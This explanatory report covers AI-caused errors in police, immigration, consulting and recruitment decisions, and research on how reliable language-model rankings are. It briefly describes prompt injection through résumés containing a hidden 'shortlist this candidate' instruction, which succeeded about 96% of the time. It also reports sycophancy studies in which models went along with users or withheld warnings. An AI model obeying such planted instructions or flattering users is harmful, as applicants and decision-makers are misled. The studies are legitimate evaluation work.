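| 1 October 2025 | A West Midlands officer speaks to Dutch police about disorder around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam in 2024 |
| 7 October | The force briefs the safety group in person |
| 9 October | The group's chair asks for a clearer reason to exclude away fans |
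| 10 October | A senior officer replies with a letter that contains false claims about Amsterdam |
| 16 October | The group recommends that Maccabi get no tickets |
| 24 October | The group meets again and receives the written report with the West Ham match |

The invented match alone probably had almost no effect on the ban. If it first appeared in the report of 24 October, it cannot have influenced the group on 16 October. The sentence about it gave only the opponent, the competition and the date, and mentioned no violence. Cooke lists it as one of eight inaccuracies in the report, and several of the others were much more damaging to the Maccabi fans.

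The report could still have affected whether the ban stayed in place, because the meeting on 24 October was supposed to consider the issue afresh. This may be why the police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct, says the report "underpinned" the decision. Cooke also thought the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they recommended the ban.

More seriously, Copilot may have contributed to the claims about Amsterdam, which did influence the ban. The force had first planned to admit the away fans, and its view of what happened in Amsterdam was the "tipping point" against them. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) reports that the committee had seen confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam originated in a Copilot query. The committee also found that some questionable information in the letter of 10 October came from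 an AI search. The group's chair received that letter six days before the ban.

The committee does not say which of the claims came from Copilot, so we can't tell how much the tool contributed. One claim was that Maccabi fans had thrown people into a river. Dutch police told Cooke that the person thrown in was a Maccabi supporter, apparently by members of a pro-Palestinian group. Other errors had human causes. The force wrote that the Dutch had deployed 5,000 officers, but Dutch commanders told Cooke that the figure was 1,200 and that they had mentioned 5,000 to the force only in connection with a match in Paris. Craig Guildford, the chief constable, told MPs that the 5,000 was a "professional assumption".

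The spoken briefing on 16 October did not repeat the errors in the letter, according to Cooke. The force also had genuine reasons for concern, including reliable intelligence that some people in Birmingham planned to arm themselves against the visitors. The group would probably have recommended the ban without the invented match. It is much harder to judge whether it would have done so without any of the false claims about Amsterdam.

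### The chief constable's evidence to MPs

Guildford twice gave the committee a wrong explanation for the West Ham claim. On 1 December 2025 he blamed "social media scraping" and denied that the claim came from an AI search. On 6 January 2026 he said, "We do not use AI", and that an officer had "basically googled" the last match. When the committee's chair asked whether that meant Google's AI function, Guildford replied that he had been told it was just a Google search.

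Six days later he wrote to the committee that the claim had come from Copilot after all. The JC, a Jewish newspaper, quotes him as saying in the letter that his earlier belief was "honestly held". The committee accepted that he had not misled it intentionally. It had seen evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that staff had not told him about it at first. But other people in the force knew by 6 January, and he had known since 1 December that MPs were interested in AI. The committee found "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

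The force accepted the false match without finding a reliable source for it. Its chief then passed on a colleague's account of where the match came from without confirming that either. Asking the officer to show the search might have settled the matter before the first hearing.

Cooke concluded that the force had shown "confirmation bias", favouring information that fitted its existing view of the Maccabi fans. He found no evidence that antisemitism had influenced its recommendation. The Home Affairs Committee agreed about confirmation bias and said the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence". It also criticised the safety group, which had accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it needed to ask for more afterwards.

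Confirmation bias makes Copilot's role harder to interpret. People who already thought the fans were dangerous had less reason to question a claim that supported this view, whether it came from a person or a machine. This explanation fits the claims about Amsterdam better than it fits the invented West Ham match, which implied nothing about the fans' behaviour. The simpler explanation for the match is that someone treated a search result as a fact.

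Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* (2026) reports that the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told Parliament she no longer had confidence in Guildford. He retired soon afterwards. His temporary replacement, Scott Green, stopped the force's use of Copilot "until further notice" and promised training, according to The JC. In August 2026 the watchdog, the IOPC (2026), announced that it was investigating Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct. It alleges that the staff member took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC has not decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

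Nobody checked Copilot's claim against an independent record before it went into the written report. The safety group might have caught some of the other errors, because official Dutch reports on Amsterdam were already public. The inaccuracies became public in late November 2025, after *The Sunday Times* asked Dutch police about claims in the report. Copilot's role came out later, during Cooke's inspection.

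### Recruits on the wrong training course

The evidence about US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) is much thinner. It comes mainly from anonymous officials who spoke to NBC News. Police1's *AI screening error led to ICE hires being deployed while undertrained* summarises their account.

In 2025 ICE was trying to hire 10,000 officers by the end of the year. Recruits who had worked in law enforcement could take a four-week online course, while everyone else needed eight weeks of in-person training at a federal centre in Georgia. ICE used an AI tool to identify the experienced applicants from their résumés. According to officials, the tool classed people as experienced because of words such as "officer", so it could include a compliance officer or someone who wrote that they hoped to become an ICE officer.

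They did not say what kind of AI it was. The reported mistake looks like keyword matching, which does not require a language model, so the case is weak evidence about how language models read résumés. It is better evidence about what happens when an organisation assigns training based on a classification without checking that classification against the résumé.

It is also unclear how many recruits the error affected. The Daily Beast relays the officials' claim that the tool classed most new applicants as law enforcement officers, but we cannot infer from this how many of them ICE hired and sent on the shorter course by mistake. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, had not commented when Police1 published its summary, so the account rests on the officials' word.

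Some of the recruits reached field offices before ICE noticed. The officials said that field offices provide more training before they deploy anyone, and that those affected had probably received some. ICE began reviewing résumés by hand and recalled affected recruits to the training centre.

A recruit who gets a shorter course has little reason to complain, unlike an applicant whom a tool rejects, so this kind of error can last longer unless the organisation looks for it. If the officials are right, ICE did not check the tool's classifications before using them to assign courses. It found the error in the autumn, more than a month into its hiring campaign, and the public learned of it only when the officials spoke to NBC.

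### Deloitte's reports for two governments

The consulting firm Deloitte left errors in finished reports that clients had paid for. Australia's employment department paid it about A$440,000 to review the rules and software for penalising jobseekers who miss their obligations. The report, which the department published in 2025, cited academic works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte later repaid part of the fee and issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the firm had used a language model.

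The government of Newfoundland and Labrador, a Canadian province, paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for a plan to deal with health worker shortages. Deloitte's report contained false citations. Its Canadian firm said it had used AI selectively to support a small number of citations and had not used it to write the report.

Deloitte stood by its recommendations in both cases. They may well have been sound, since a report can reach a good conclusion despite a false reference. But clients pay for an outside evaluation partly because they can't easily do the work themselves. They need references to see what the advice is based on. If the recommendations don't depend on the cited works, it is unclear why the report cited them.

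As the presenter, Deloitte had the best opportunity to check, and only had to look up each reference before delivering the report. The governments could also have checked a sample before publishing, but they may have assumed that a large consulting firm had already checked the references. Outsiders found the errors instead. In Australia, Christopher Rudge, a legal academic, recognised that some of the cited works could not be real, and in Canada, a local news site, *The Independent*, discovered the problem.

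### Wrong scores at Publicjobs

Publicjobs recruits staff for the Irish civil service and other public bodies. In a 2026 case, more than 12,500 candidates received wrong scores and rankings. The review reportedly attributes the errors to failures in systems and communication, so the case does not show an AI model misjudging people.

The candidates were still in much the same position as an applicant whom a language model has ranked wrongly. They received a score and a rank, and could not have told from either that something had gone wrong. A wrong score looks just as official from ordinary software as from AI. Any automated system can also repeat one mistake thousands of times before anyone notices, while a person marking tests by hand would probably make fewer identical errors.

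The cause affects how an organisation can repair the damage. If software has applied a fixed rule wrongly, staff can correct the rule and recalculate every score. A language model's errors may differ from one candidate to the next, so finding one does not necessarily reveal the others. Running the model again may also produce new errors.

Staff can check for both kinds of error in the same way before results go out. They can use the original answers to recalculate scores for a sample of candidates independently, then compare these with the scores the system is about to send. The check missing at Publicjobs seems to have been at this stage, between calculating the results and releasing them.

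## How far can a ranking made by a language model be trusted?

A language model can often tell a clearly stronger option from a clearly weaker one if the difference is stated in the text. It is much less reliable when options are close, and those are the ones a cut-off has to separate. Presenting the options in a different order, rewording the prompt or running the model again can change which one ranks higher. On grant applications, where experts often disagree with each other, models agree only weakly with experts, though in one large study they did so almost as much as individual reviewers agreed with one another.

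### Three ways to get a ranking

A funder with 200 applications can ask a model to score each one alone, compare them two at a time, or rank the whole list at once.

Scoring each application alone takes 200 requests. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found that the format of the answer strongly affects how well a model detects differences in qualifications. The researchers started with résumés that met the requirements of 14 jobs, then made versions with up to three required qualifications removed or up to three desirable ones added. Four recent open models judged the resulting 210 résumés 20 times each. Scores out of 100 picked up the changes better than a five-point scale did, and "shortlist or reject" was the least sensitive. For one software job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72 to 59.5 when the résumé lost three required qualifications, yet the model shortlisted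 every version every time.

Comparing in pairs takes many more requests. For n options there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so 200 applications make 19,900, or 39,800 requests if the model sees each pair in both orders. The funder then has to turn wins and losses into a ranking. A common method is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option i a strength w_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = w_i / (w_i + w_j)

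If one application has a strength of 3 and another a strength of 1, the first should win 75% of the time. Software finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable, and the funder sorts the applications by strength. This works without comparing every pair, but fewer comparisons make the ranking less stable.

*Who can we trust?* (2026) describes pairwise comparison as more stable than scoring and closer to human judgement. That claim rests on research from 2023 and 2024. Unlike scoring each option separately, pairwise comparison can be affected by which of the two options comes first.

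A model can rank a whole list in a single request, but it has to consider all the cases at once. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) calls this error-prone for large groups, because the length of the list and the order in which the cases are presented both affect the result.

To compare two rankings of the same options, researchers often use Kendall's tau. It takes every pair of options and asks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

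τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (n(n−1)/2)

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Five options form ten pairs, so if two rankings differ only by a swap of neighbours, they agree on nine pairs and disagree on one, and tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Tau counts every pair equally, so it can be close to 1 even when the rankings differ where it matters most. If two rankings of 200 grant applications differ only in the order of numbers 60 and 61, tau is 0.9999, but with money for only 60 grants, the swap changes who gets the last one.

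### The order of presentation

Roy and colleagues showed four models pairs of résumés, each pair in both orders. All four chose the stronger résumé more often when it came second. The difference was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and these two models chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker candidate was then more likely to win, but the models could also declare a tie, so some of the cases where the stronger résumé didn't win may have been ties.

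The models also received lists of four résumés in all 24 possible orders. The strongest résumé was the most likely to win overall, but its chances were best when it was listed last and fell the closer it was to the top. Trying every order is impractical for longer lists, since ten résumés can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways.

Other models have the opposite bias. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models tended to choose items near the start of the prompt. A user therefore can't correct for the effect by always giving extra credit to the option in the same position.

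The largest recent comparison suggests that order bias has almost disappeared in some models but remains serious in others. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models released up to March 2026. Each model judged pairs of chatbot answers in both orders, so a model unaffected by order would choose the first answer half the time.

| Model | Released | Distance from 50%, in percentage points |
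|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 12.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 19.2 |

Release date is a poor guide to how well a model does, since GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-4o. Small and cheap models tended to do worst. These averages also hide some of the effect of answer order, because a model can pick the first answer in one pair and the second in another, and the two cancel out. For the typical model, swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict on about 9% of ordinary pairs and 17% of harder ones.

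Norman and colleagues turned off the step in which some models reason before answering, so those models might do better in normal use. They also tested the models on chatbot answers, and the results may not apply to job applications. Roy's models were probably more sensitive to order than most of Norman's, but the two studies used different models and different material, so it's hard to say which of these explains the gap.

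### Different results on repeated runs

A model can also give different judgements when given the same prompt again. How often this happens varies widely. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the same answers three times and gave identical scores to 94% of them. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent model on one set of chatbot answers, Qwen 3, gave the same judgement all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

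Part of the reason may be temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at zero, the least random setting. But temperature can't be the whole explanation. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested two Qwen3 models at five temperatures and found that temperature barely changed how unstable their verdicts on pairs were. The difficulty of the comparison mattered far more, with the smaller model's instability score rising from about 0.13 on easy pairs to about 0.38 on hard ones.

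Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 compare pairs of answers, repeating each comparison 50 times. The two answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for that pair. About a third of the pairs always got the same verdict, but for more than a quarter, over 20% of the verdicts went against the majority. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between repeats, which may have caused some of this disagreement. On average, a majority vote needed 11 repeats to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from all 50.

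A model that always gives the same answer isn't necessarily a better judge, because it may be repeating the same mistake. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable model in Norman's study and also the most biased by order.

Averaging several scores has the same limitation. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English at least three times each. Averaging two runs was enough to make a model's scores fairly repeatable. But on three of the four English essay sets, the scores were still less accurate than those of a second trained human marker. Averaging reduces random error, but if a model undervalues plain writing on every run, the average will too.

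### Cycles

A language model that compares applications in pairs may put application 41 above 87, 87 above 112, and 112 above 41. Any ranking of the three then contradicts at least one of those comparisons.

The Bradley–Terry model still returns a strength for each application. If these three are the only ones, each has one win and one loss, so they tie. In a larger set, their results against other applications decide which of them comes first, and the user sees an ordinary list with no sign of the contradiction. Pokharel and colleagues argue that this is unfair to the people ranked, because their places depend on how the method happens to resolve the cycle.

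Their preferred measure is the coefficient of consistency, from the statisticians Kendall and Smith:

ζ = 1 − T / T_max

T is the number of groups of three that form a cycle, and T_max is the largest number possible. A ζ of 1 means there are no cycles. For a long list, ζ is roughly 1 minus four times the share of cyclic groups, so if 5% are cyclic, ζ is about 0.8. If a judge tossed a coin for every pair, about a quarter of the groups would be cyclic and ζ would be close to 0.

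A ranking without cycles may still be worthless. If someone shuffled the applications at random and answered every question according to that order, there would be no cycles, but the next shuffle would give an unrelated ranking. Pokharel and colleagues therefore measured consistency within a run and stability between runs separately, using records of people seeking housing in St Louis and patients arriving at emergency departments. Of three small open models, Llama had the fewest cycles on all four datasets, but Qwen was the most stable between runs on all four, despite having the most cycles on three of them.

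Pokharel and colleagues also report that the share of cycles stayed about the same as the number of cases grew. This doesn't tell us much about long lists, because they drew the smaller sets at random from the larger ones, and a random sample will on average have the same share of cycles as the whole. For the same reason, a funder could estimate the share from a random sample of applications, and comparing every pair in a sample of thirty takes only 435 comparisons.

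*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes that cycles are most common where options are nearly equal. In the tests of the two Qwen3 models, violations of a consistent order were roughly three times as common on hard material as on easy material. Stronger models seem to produce fewer cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found fewer with GPT-4o than with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, and almost none when the models scored options one at a time. Asking the models to reason before comparing made them more accurate but also produced more cycles. So a low number of cycles is desirable, but it isn't a substitute for measuring accuracy.

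### Wording, models and versions

Two prompts that mean the same thing to a person can lead a language model to pick different winners. When Yagubyan reworded the comparison prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested. The test used small, older models and only ten questions, so the exact figure may not hold for newer models.

Ambiguity in the request is a separate problem that a better model can't fully solve. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, tested four models from late 2025 or earlier on 30 business decisions with vague goals or missing information. The advice improved when people first clarified the ambiguous points, most of all in how well it kept to the stated constraints. No one had clarified the humanities grants prompt in this way, and it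 left "DEI" and "at all" undefined.

The choice of model matters too, especially where there is a pass mark. In Sunkavalli's study, the strictest and most lenient models differed by an average of 219 points out of 1,000 when scoring the same Portuguese essays. Yet all 12 models had similar correlations with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlations don't measure this difference in strictness, because subtracting 200 points from every essay leaves their order unchanged. Such a shift wouldn't change which applicants a funder chooses if it takes the best 60, but it would matter a great deal to an employer that rejects everyone below 600.

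Roy and colleagues looked for the score at which each model began to shortlist candidates. It was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, but 73 for the other two. Two of the models would therefore shortlist a candidate who scored 65, but the other two would not.

Updates to a model can have a similar effect. All five version changes that Sunkavalli examined shifted the scores, by up to 133 points. A funder that scored half its applications before such an update and half afterwards would favour one half for no good reason, which would distort the ranking even if there were no pass mark.

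The applicants' own words are also part of the prompt, so irrelevant details in them can change a score. Roy and colleagues added different Indian surnames to otherwise identical résumés to look for caste bias. They found no consistent effect, but some individual scores changed a lot. GPT-OSS-120B scored the same weakened résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under the name Pooja Duraisamy. They picked out such cases afterwards from a large number of scores, so the cases show how much a score can change rather than how much it usually does.

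An applicant can exploit this by hiding an instruction in the résumé, such as "shortlist this candidate". In Roy's tests, such instructions worked about 96% of the time when protection was weak. Clearly separating the résumé from the employer's instructions reduced the success rate to below 6% in the best case.

### Preference for text written by a model

Applicants increasingly use language models to write their applications, so it matters whether the model doing the ranking favours such text. This is hard to test properly because a model's version may simply be better written. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), a model compares two summaries of the same person's résumé, one that it generated itself and one by a human or another model. The test leaves out the rest of the résumé, which is the same in both cases, and presents the two summaries in random order.

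The European Southern Observatory ran a much smaller trial, which Jerabkova, Boffin and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scientific Text Analysis with Robots applied to observatory proposals*. They had ChatGPT rewrite five proposals for telescope time and then assess both versions, and it tended to prefer its own. Five proposals are too few to measure the size of the effect, and the trial used ChatGPT 3.5 and 4, which are now old. Pokharel and colleagues list self-preference among the systematic faults that earlier researchers identified, but neither they nor Norman and colleagues measured it in newer models.

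Length has become less important as a possible cause. AI rewriting often makes text longer, which would have helped it with older models, since they often favoured longer answers. When the observatory's team asked ChatGPT and Gemini to improve a 101-word abstract, the new versions were 205 and 170 words long. In Norman's study, length had almost no relationship with the verdict for any of the 21 models. That result comes from a single prompt and one kind of material, and a model could still favour its own phrasing without favouring length.

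Rewriting can also introduce errors. Gemini's version of the abstract named the wrong instrument and changed what the astronomers planned to study. A ranking that favours polished writing could therefore place a less accurate proposal higher.

### Agreement with what the user seems to want

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with what the user appears to believe or want. Training a model to give responses that people like can encourage it, because people tend to give higher ratings to answers they agree with.

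A user who asks for a ranking can reveal the desired result without meaning to. Someone who asks "Which of these weak projects should we cut?" has told the model that the projects are weak and that some must go. There is little direct evidence on how much such hints change recent models' rankings, but research on business advice gives some idea.

Ozturk Birim and colleagues gave their four models instructions from managers that rested on flawed assumptions. Some models challenged the assumptions and others tended to comply, so sycophancy depends partly on the model.

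*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) found a more uniform effect in GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Claude models. Each scenario described a correlation between a company's use of AI and some result, without enough evidence to show that one caused the other. The models' responses included this caveat in 92% to 100% of trials when the prompt asked for an academic assessment, but in only 7% to 18% when it asked for practical advice. The models could evidently detect the problem, but usually left it out of their recommendations.

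Asking the models to reconsider the judgement in terms of cause and effect restored the warning in 71% to 100% of cases. Okumura takes this as evidence that the models had withheld a warning they were able to give. They may also have been following the user again, because the follow-up indicated what kind of problem to look for. A manager who doesn't already suspect the problem would not know to make this request.

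A user can also tell the model what result to give. Roy and colleagues had users without the necessary authority ask it to waive a requirement, shortlist a candidate regardless of qualifications, or reject a qualified one. About 65% of these requests succeeded when the prompt contained few restrictions, and clear rules about who could change what reduced this to 1% in the best case. A model without such rules can't know who is allowed to give an instruction, so following one isn't quite sycophancy, but the resulting score looks the same as one based on the résumé.

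### What noise does at a cut-off

Suppose two candidates differ by 2 points in true merit, and each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the weaker candidate will score higher about 32% of the time.

The weaker candidate wins if the errors favour them by more than 2 points. The difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.24 points, so 2 points is 0.47 standard deviations. About 32% of the area under a bell curve lies beyond that distance on one side, so the weaker candidate wins about 32% of the time.

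Averaging five independent scores for each candidate would cut the figure to about 15%, but it would not remove an error the model makes on every run.

An error of this size would almost never matter for candidates who are 20 points apart, but many applications usually fall close to a funder's cutoff. Models make the crowding worse by using only a small part of the scale. In Thelwall and colleagues' study of 2,267 British research proposals, one call had 524 applications scored from 1 to 6. The human reviewers' scores had a standard deviation of 0.82, compared with 0.29 for the scores of the best model, Gemma 3 27B, averaged over ten prompts.

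Those figures allow a rough estimate of how much one answer could change an application's place in the ranking. If one of the ten answers had been a 5 instead of a 4, the average would have risen by 0.1. If the averages followed a bell curve, this would have moved an application near the top fifth up by about 50 places.

A ranked list shows that one application is 60th and another 61st, but not whether their scores were 10 points apart or a hundredth of a point, or that a second run might have swapped them. In Yagubyan's study, the models regularly named a winner between two answers even though their own scores for the two differed, on average, by less than 0.4 points out of 10.

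*MÖVE* (2026) ranks language models for use in the German public sector. When a model repeated its ratings ten times, the uncertainty was about as large as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking, so the paper recommends reading the ranking as broad tiers. An organisation could read a ranking of applications the same way, but it would still need some way of choosing within the tier that contains the cut-off.

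### Do models agree with experts?

A fair assessment has to compare models with the people who would otherwise do the ranking, and those people disagree a lot. In Thelwall's study, the correlation between two reviewers of the same proposal averaged only 0.24. The correlation between Gemma 3 27B and a single reviewer averaged 0.19, so the model agreed with a reviewer only slightly less than another reviewer did.

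The model was also at a disadvantage because it received only two sections of each proposal, while the reviewers could judge the budget, the team and the ethics too. Confidentiality rules limited Thelwall and colleagues to testing small and medium-sized open models. A larger model might have done better, although in this study two models that reason before answering did worse than Gemma.

Sandström and Thelwall argue that disagreement between reviewers limits how well any system can agree with them, so a weak correlation doesn't mean the model is bad. They are right, but the limit is higher than it may seem. If reviewers' errors are independent, a perfect judge of what the reviewers have in common would correlate with a single reviewer at the square root of 0.24, or about 0.49. Gemma's 0.19 is well below that, even though averaging ten answers removed much of its random error.

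The model did worse in the comparison with the funding panels. Panel members' first scores had an average correlation of 0.38 with one another, but only 0.14 with Gemma's. Part of this gap may be because panel members had all seen the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, and the model had not. Panel members may also have agreed more because they had more experience with the scale. Thelwall and colleagues conclude that the model could perhaps replace one reviewer or help to find the weakest proposals, but not replace the panel.

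Models do much better when there is a right answer. One of Norman's tests used pairs of answers, for instance in mathematics or coding, in which one was objectively correct. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the label marking the correct answer on 96% of pairs. Its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.88 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect). That is a considerable improvement on Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, which had a kappa of 0.28.

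The same recent models did less well on a test of people's preferences. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human choice 85% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't explain all of it, because 85% agreement with three equally likely answers (first, second or tie) would give a kappa of about 0.77. The 85% figure excludes pairs that people called a tie, whereas kappa apparently includes them. The most likely explanation is that the models often disagreed with people about which pairs were ties. This is a serious weakness in a ranking, because a confident order is most misleading when people consider the options equal.

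Even when a criterion determines which résumé should come first, people don't always agree. Roy and colleagues asked 15 specialists to confirm the intended order of the résumés in their study, and average agreement was 81%. If the criterion is "the most promising research", there may be no correct order among the good proposals, and agreement with experts shows only that the model ranks proposals much as they do.

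Replacing all reviewers with one model would be unsafe even if the model agreed with them as well as they agree with one another. A reviewer who dislikes a method affects only the few proposals they read, while a model that undervalued the method would mark down every proposal that used it.

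## Can managers and executives tell when the AI is wrong?

Managers often miss errors in AI output, but they seem to miss about as many in work they believe a colleague did. In an experiment with 813 human resources and finance managers, participants caught about 41% of the errors planted in job descriptions and budgets, and on average it made no difference whether they thought the author was an AI or a person. In other experiments, with people from a university laboratory and an online panel, participants who asked a chatbot for help followed most of its wrong answers. Payment and immediate feedback doubled the share of wrong answers they rejected, so they could catch at least some of the errors they would otherwise have missed.

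None of these experiments had participants check an AI ranking. A mistake in a ranking is harder to see than a wrong figure in a budget, so managers may well do worse with rankings than these results suggest.

### Executives forecasting Nvidia's share price

For *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked about 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chip maker Nvidia one month ahead. Each participant saw a chart of the recent price and made a first forecast in private (Çelebi, 2025, *AI made executives worse at stock picking*). Half then discussed Nvidia with peers, while the other half consulted ChatGPT. Everyone could revise their forecast afterwards.

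The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and overconfident, and their revised forecasts were less accurate than their first ones. The people who talked to their peers became more cautious and more accurate. Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT relied on past trends, that users gave its answers too much authority, and that it lacked the caution a person might feel about a share that has already risen a long way. They also suggest that peers can talk each other out of extreme forecasts.

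The result on accuracy depends partly on what Nvidia's shares did next. Çelebi reports that the researchers chose Nvidia because its price had risen so much. If it had kept rising as fast, the optimists might have been more accurate with the same reasoning. The increase in confidence is firmer evidence, because it doesn't depend on the market. But the study had no group that reconsidered its forecasts without help, and people may become surer of a forecast just by going over it a second time.

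The experiment also didn't test whether executives can spot an error. Nobody can look up next month's share price, so the participants had no false statement to find and no source to check the advice against. It does suggest that a detailed answer can make executives more certain without making them better informed. That would matter to an approver deciding whether a list needs further checking.

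### Planted errors in job descriptions and budgets

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether managers and executives can tell when AI is wrong. Wiles works at Boston University, and her three co-authors work at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. They surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in HR and finance, and 857 of them returned about a week later for the experiment. The researchers excluded 44 who failed an attention check, leaving 813 participants.

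The HR managers reviewed job descriptions and the finance managers reviewed budgets. Each person had 20 minutes for up to five documents, all with built-in errors, and could highlight, flag and comment on the text. Everyone in the same field got the same documents, but the researchers gave three different accounts of who had drafted them:

- an AI tool that the manager had used
- "ALEX-3", an AI employee who reported to the manager and appeared on the department's organisation chart
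- "Alex", a human employee in the same position

The table shows the share of errors that managers caught. The figures for the AI employee and human employee combine the AI tool group's average with the difference Wiles and colleagues estimated.

| Managers | Told "AI tool" | Told "AI employee" | Told "human employee" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| Employer has no AI on its organisation chart | 42% | 44% | 41% |
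| Employer has AI on its organisation chart | 37% | 30% | 42% |

The top row is the best evidence available on the general question. Managers missed nearly six errors in ten, but they missed just as many when they thought a person had written the document. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that managers in general check a text less carefully when they know an AI wrote it.

Some managers may not have noticed who was supposed to have drafted the documents, which would hide a real difference. Only about 76% of the AI tool group could say afterwards who had drafted them, compared with nearly 90% of the AI employee group.

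The 41% figure probably underestimates what managers can find, since they had only twenty minutes to review five documents and would presumably find more with more time. But they had sat down to review documents and had tools for flagging mistakes, so they probably found more than they would at work. The figure also leaves out 100 participants who never submitted a reviewed document.

The managers raised false alarms too. About 70% of the passages they flagged contained a real error, and the other 30% were fine. Someone who flagged every line would catch every error, so a detection rate means little without the number of false alarms. Wiles and colleagues combined the two in a measure called F1:

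F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 combines precision, the share of flags that point to real errors, and recall, the share of errors caught. A manager who flags every error and nothing else scores 1. The AI tool group averaged 0.48.

### The effect of putting AI on the organisation chart

In the survey, 23% of managers said their organisation listed AI agents (AI systems that can carry out tasks on their own) on its organisation or workflow chart. Within this group, managers who thought ALEX-3 had drafted the documents caught about 30% of the errors, compared with 37% for those who thought they were reviewing a tool's output.

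This result has been cited more widely than the average. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports an 18% drop without mentioning that it applies to a minority of managers. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, also presents it as a general finding. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, is more careful, noting that the differences among the three groups were generally not statistically significant. According to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, a July 2026 revision of the paper shows the same pattern, with hardly any effect for most managers.

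The size of the drop also depends on the measure. The 16% in the paper's summary is the fall in F1, from 0.44 to about 0.37. Errors caught fell by 7 points, from 37 to 30, or about a fifth.

Relying heavily on this subgroup would be a mistake. If it made up 23% of the experiment, as it did of the survey, each of its three groups had only about 60 managers. The difference from other organisations narrowly passed the usual test of statistical significance. The researchers also couldn't assign managers at random to organisations with or without AI on the chart, and those with it tended to be larger. Wiles and colleagues split the sample by firm size, industry and daily use of AI instead, and none of these splits produced the same pattern. That makes their explanation more plausible, but the March 2026 paper is marked as preliminary and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment yet.

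### Do managers know how much they have missed?

To test whether managers could judge their own work, Wiles and colleagues also asked them if they wanted someone else to review the documents again. When a second review cost nothing, about 97% of those in the AI tool group said yes, so we can learn little from their answers.

The researchers then used tickets to attach stakes to the question. A manager who asked for a second review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost three if they had caught more. Those who declined kept the tickets they had. A manager with a good sense of their own performance would therefore ask only if they thought they had caught fewer than half.

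In the AI tool group, 46% asked, and their decisions matched their actual performance 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. Since the average manager caught only 41% of the errors, someone who always assumed they had missed most of them would probably have done about as well. Managers who have just checked a document evidently have little idea whether they found most of the mistakes.

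Managers did worst at catching errors when their organisation chart included AI and the author was called an AI employee, but they were also more likely to get a second review when they needed one. In these organisations, calling the author an AI employee raised requests for a second review from 50% to about 72%, and the share of decisions that matched performance from roughly 51% to 68%.

These managers may have asked for help more often because they knew they hadn't looked very hard. Wiles told HCAMag that such managers are "kicking it down the road" and don't necessarily think that the work is good. Or they may have asked for some unrelated reason, and it happened to help because their reviews were poor. Managers' average confidence when they signed off the documents hardly differed among the groups, so a colleague could not have told from their stated confidence that some had checked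 less well.

### Consultants with a problem that GPT-4 could not solve

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports an experiment with 758 BCG consultants, some of whom had access to AI. On a business problem that the researchers chose because it lay outside the model's ability, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those without.

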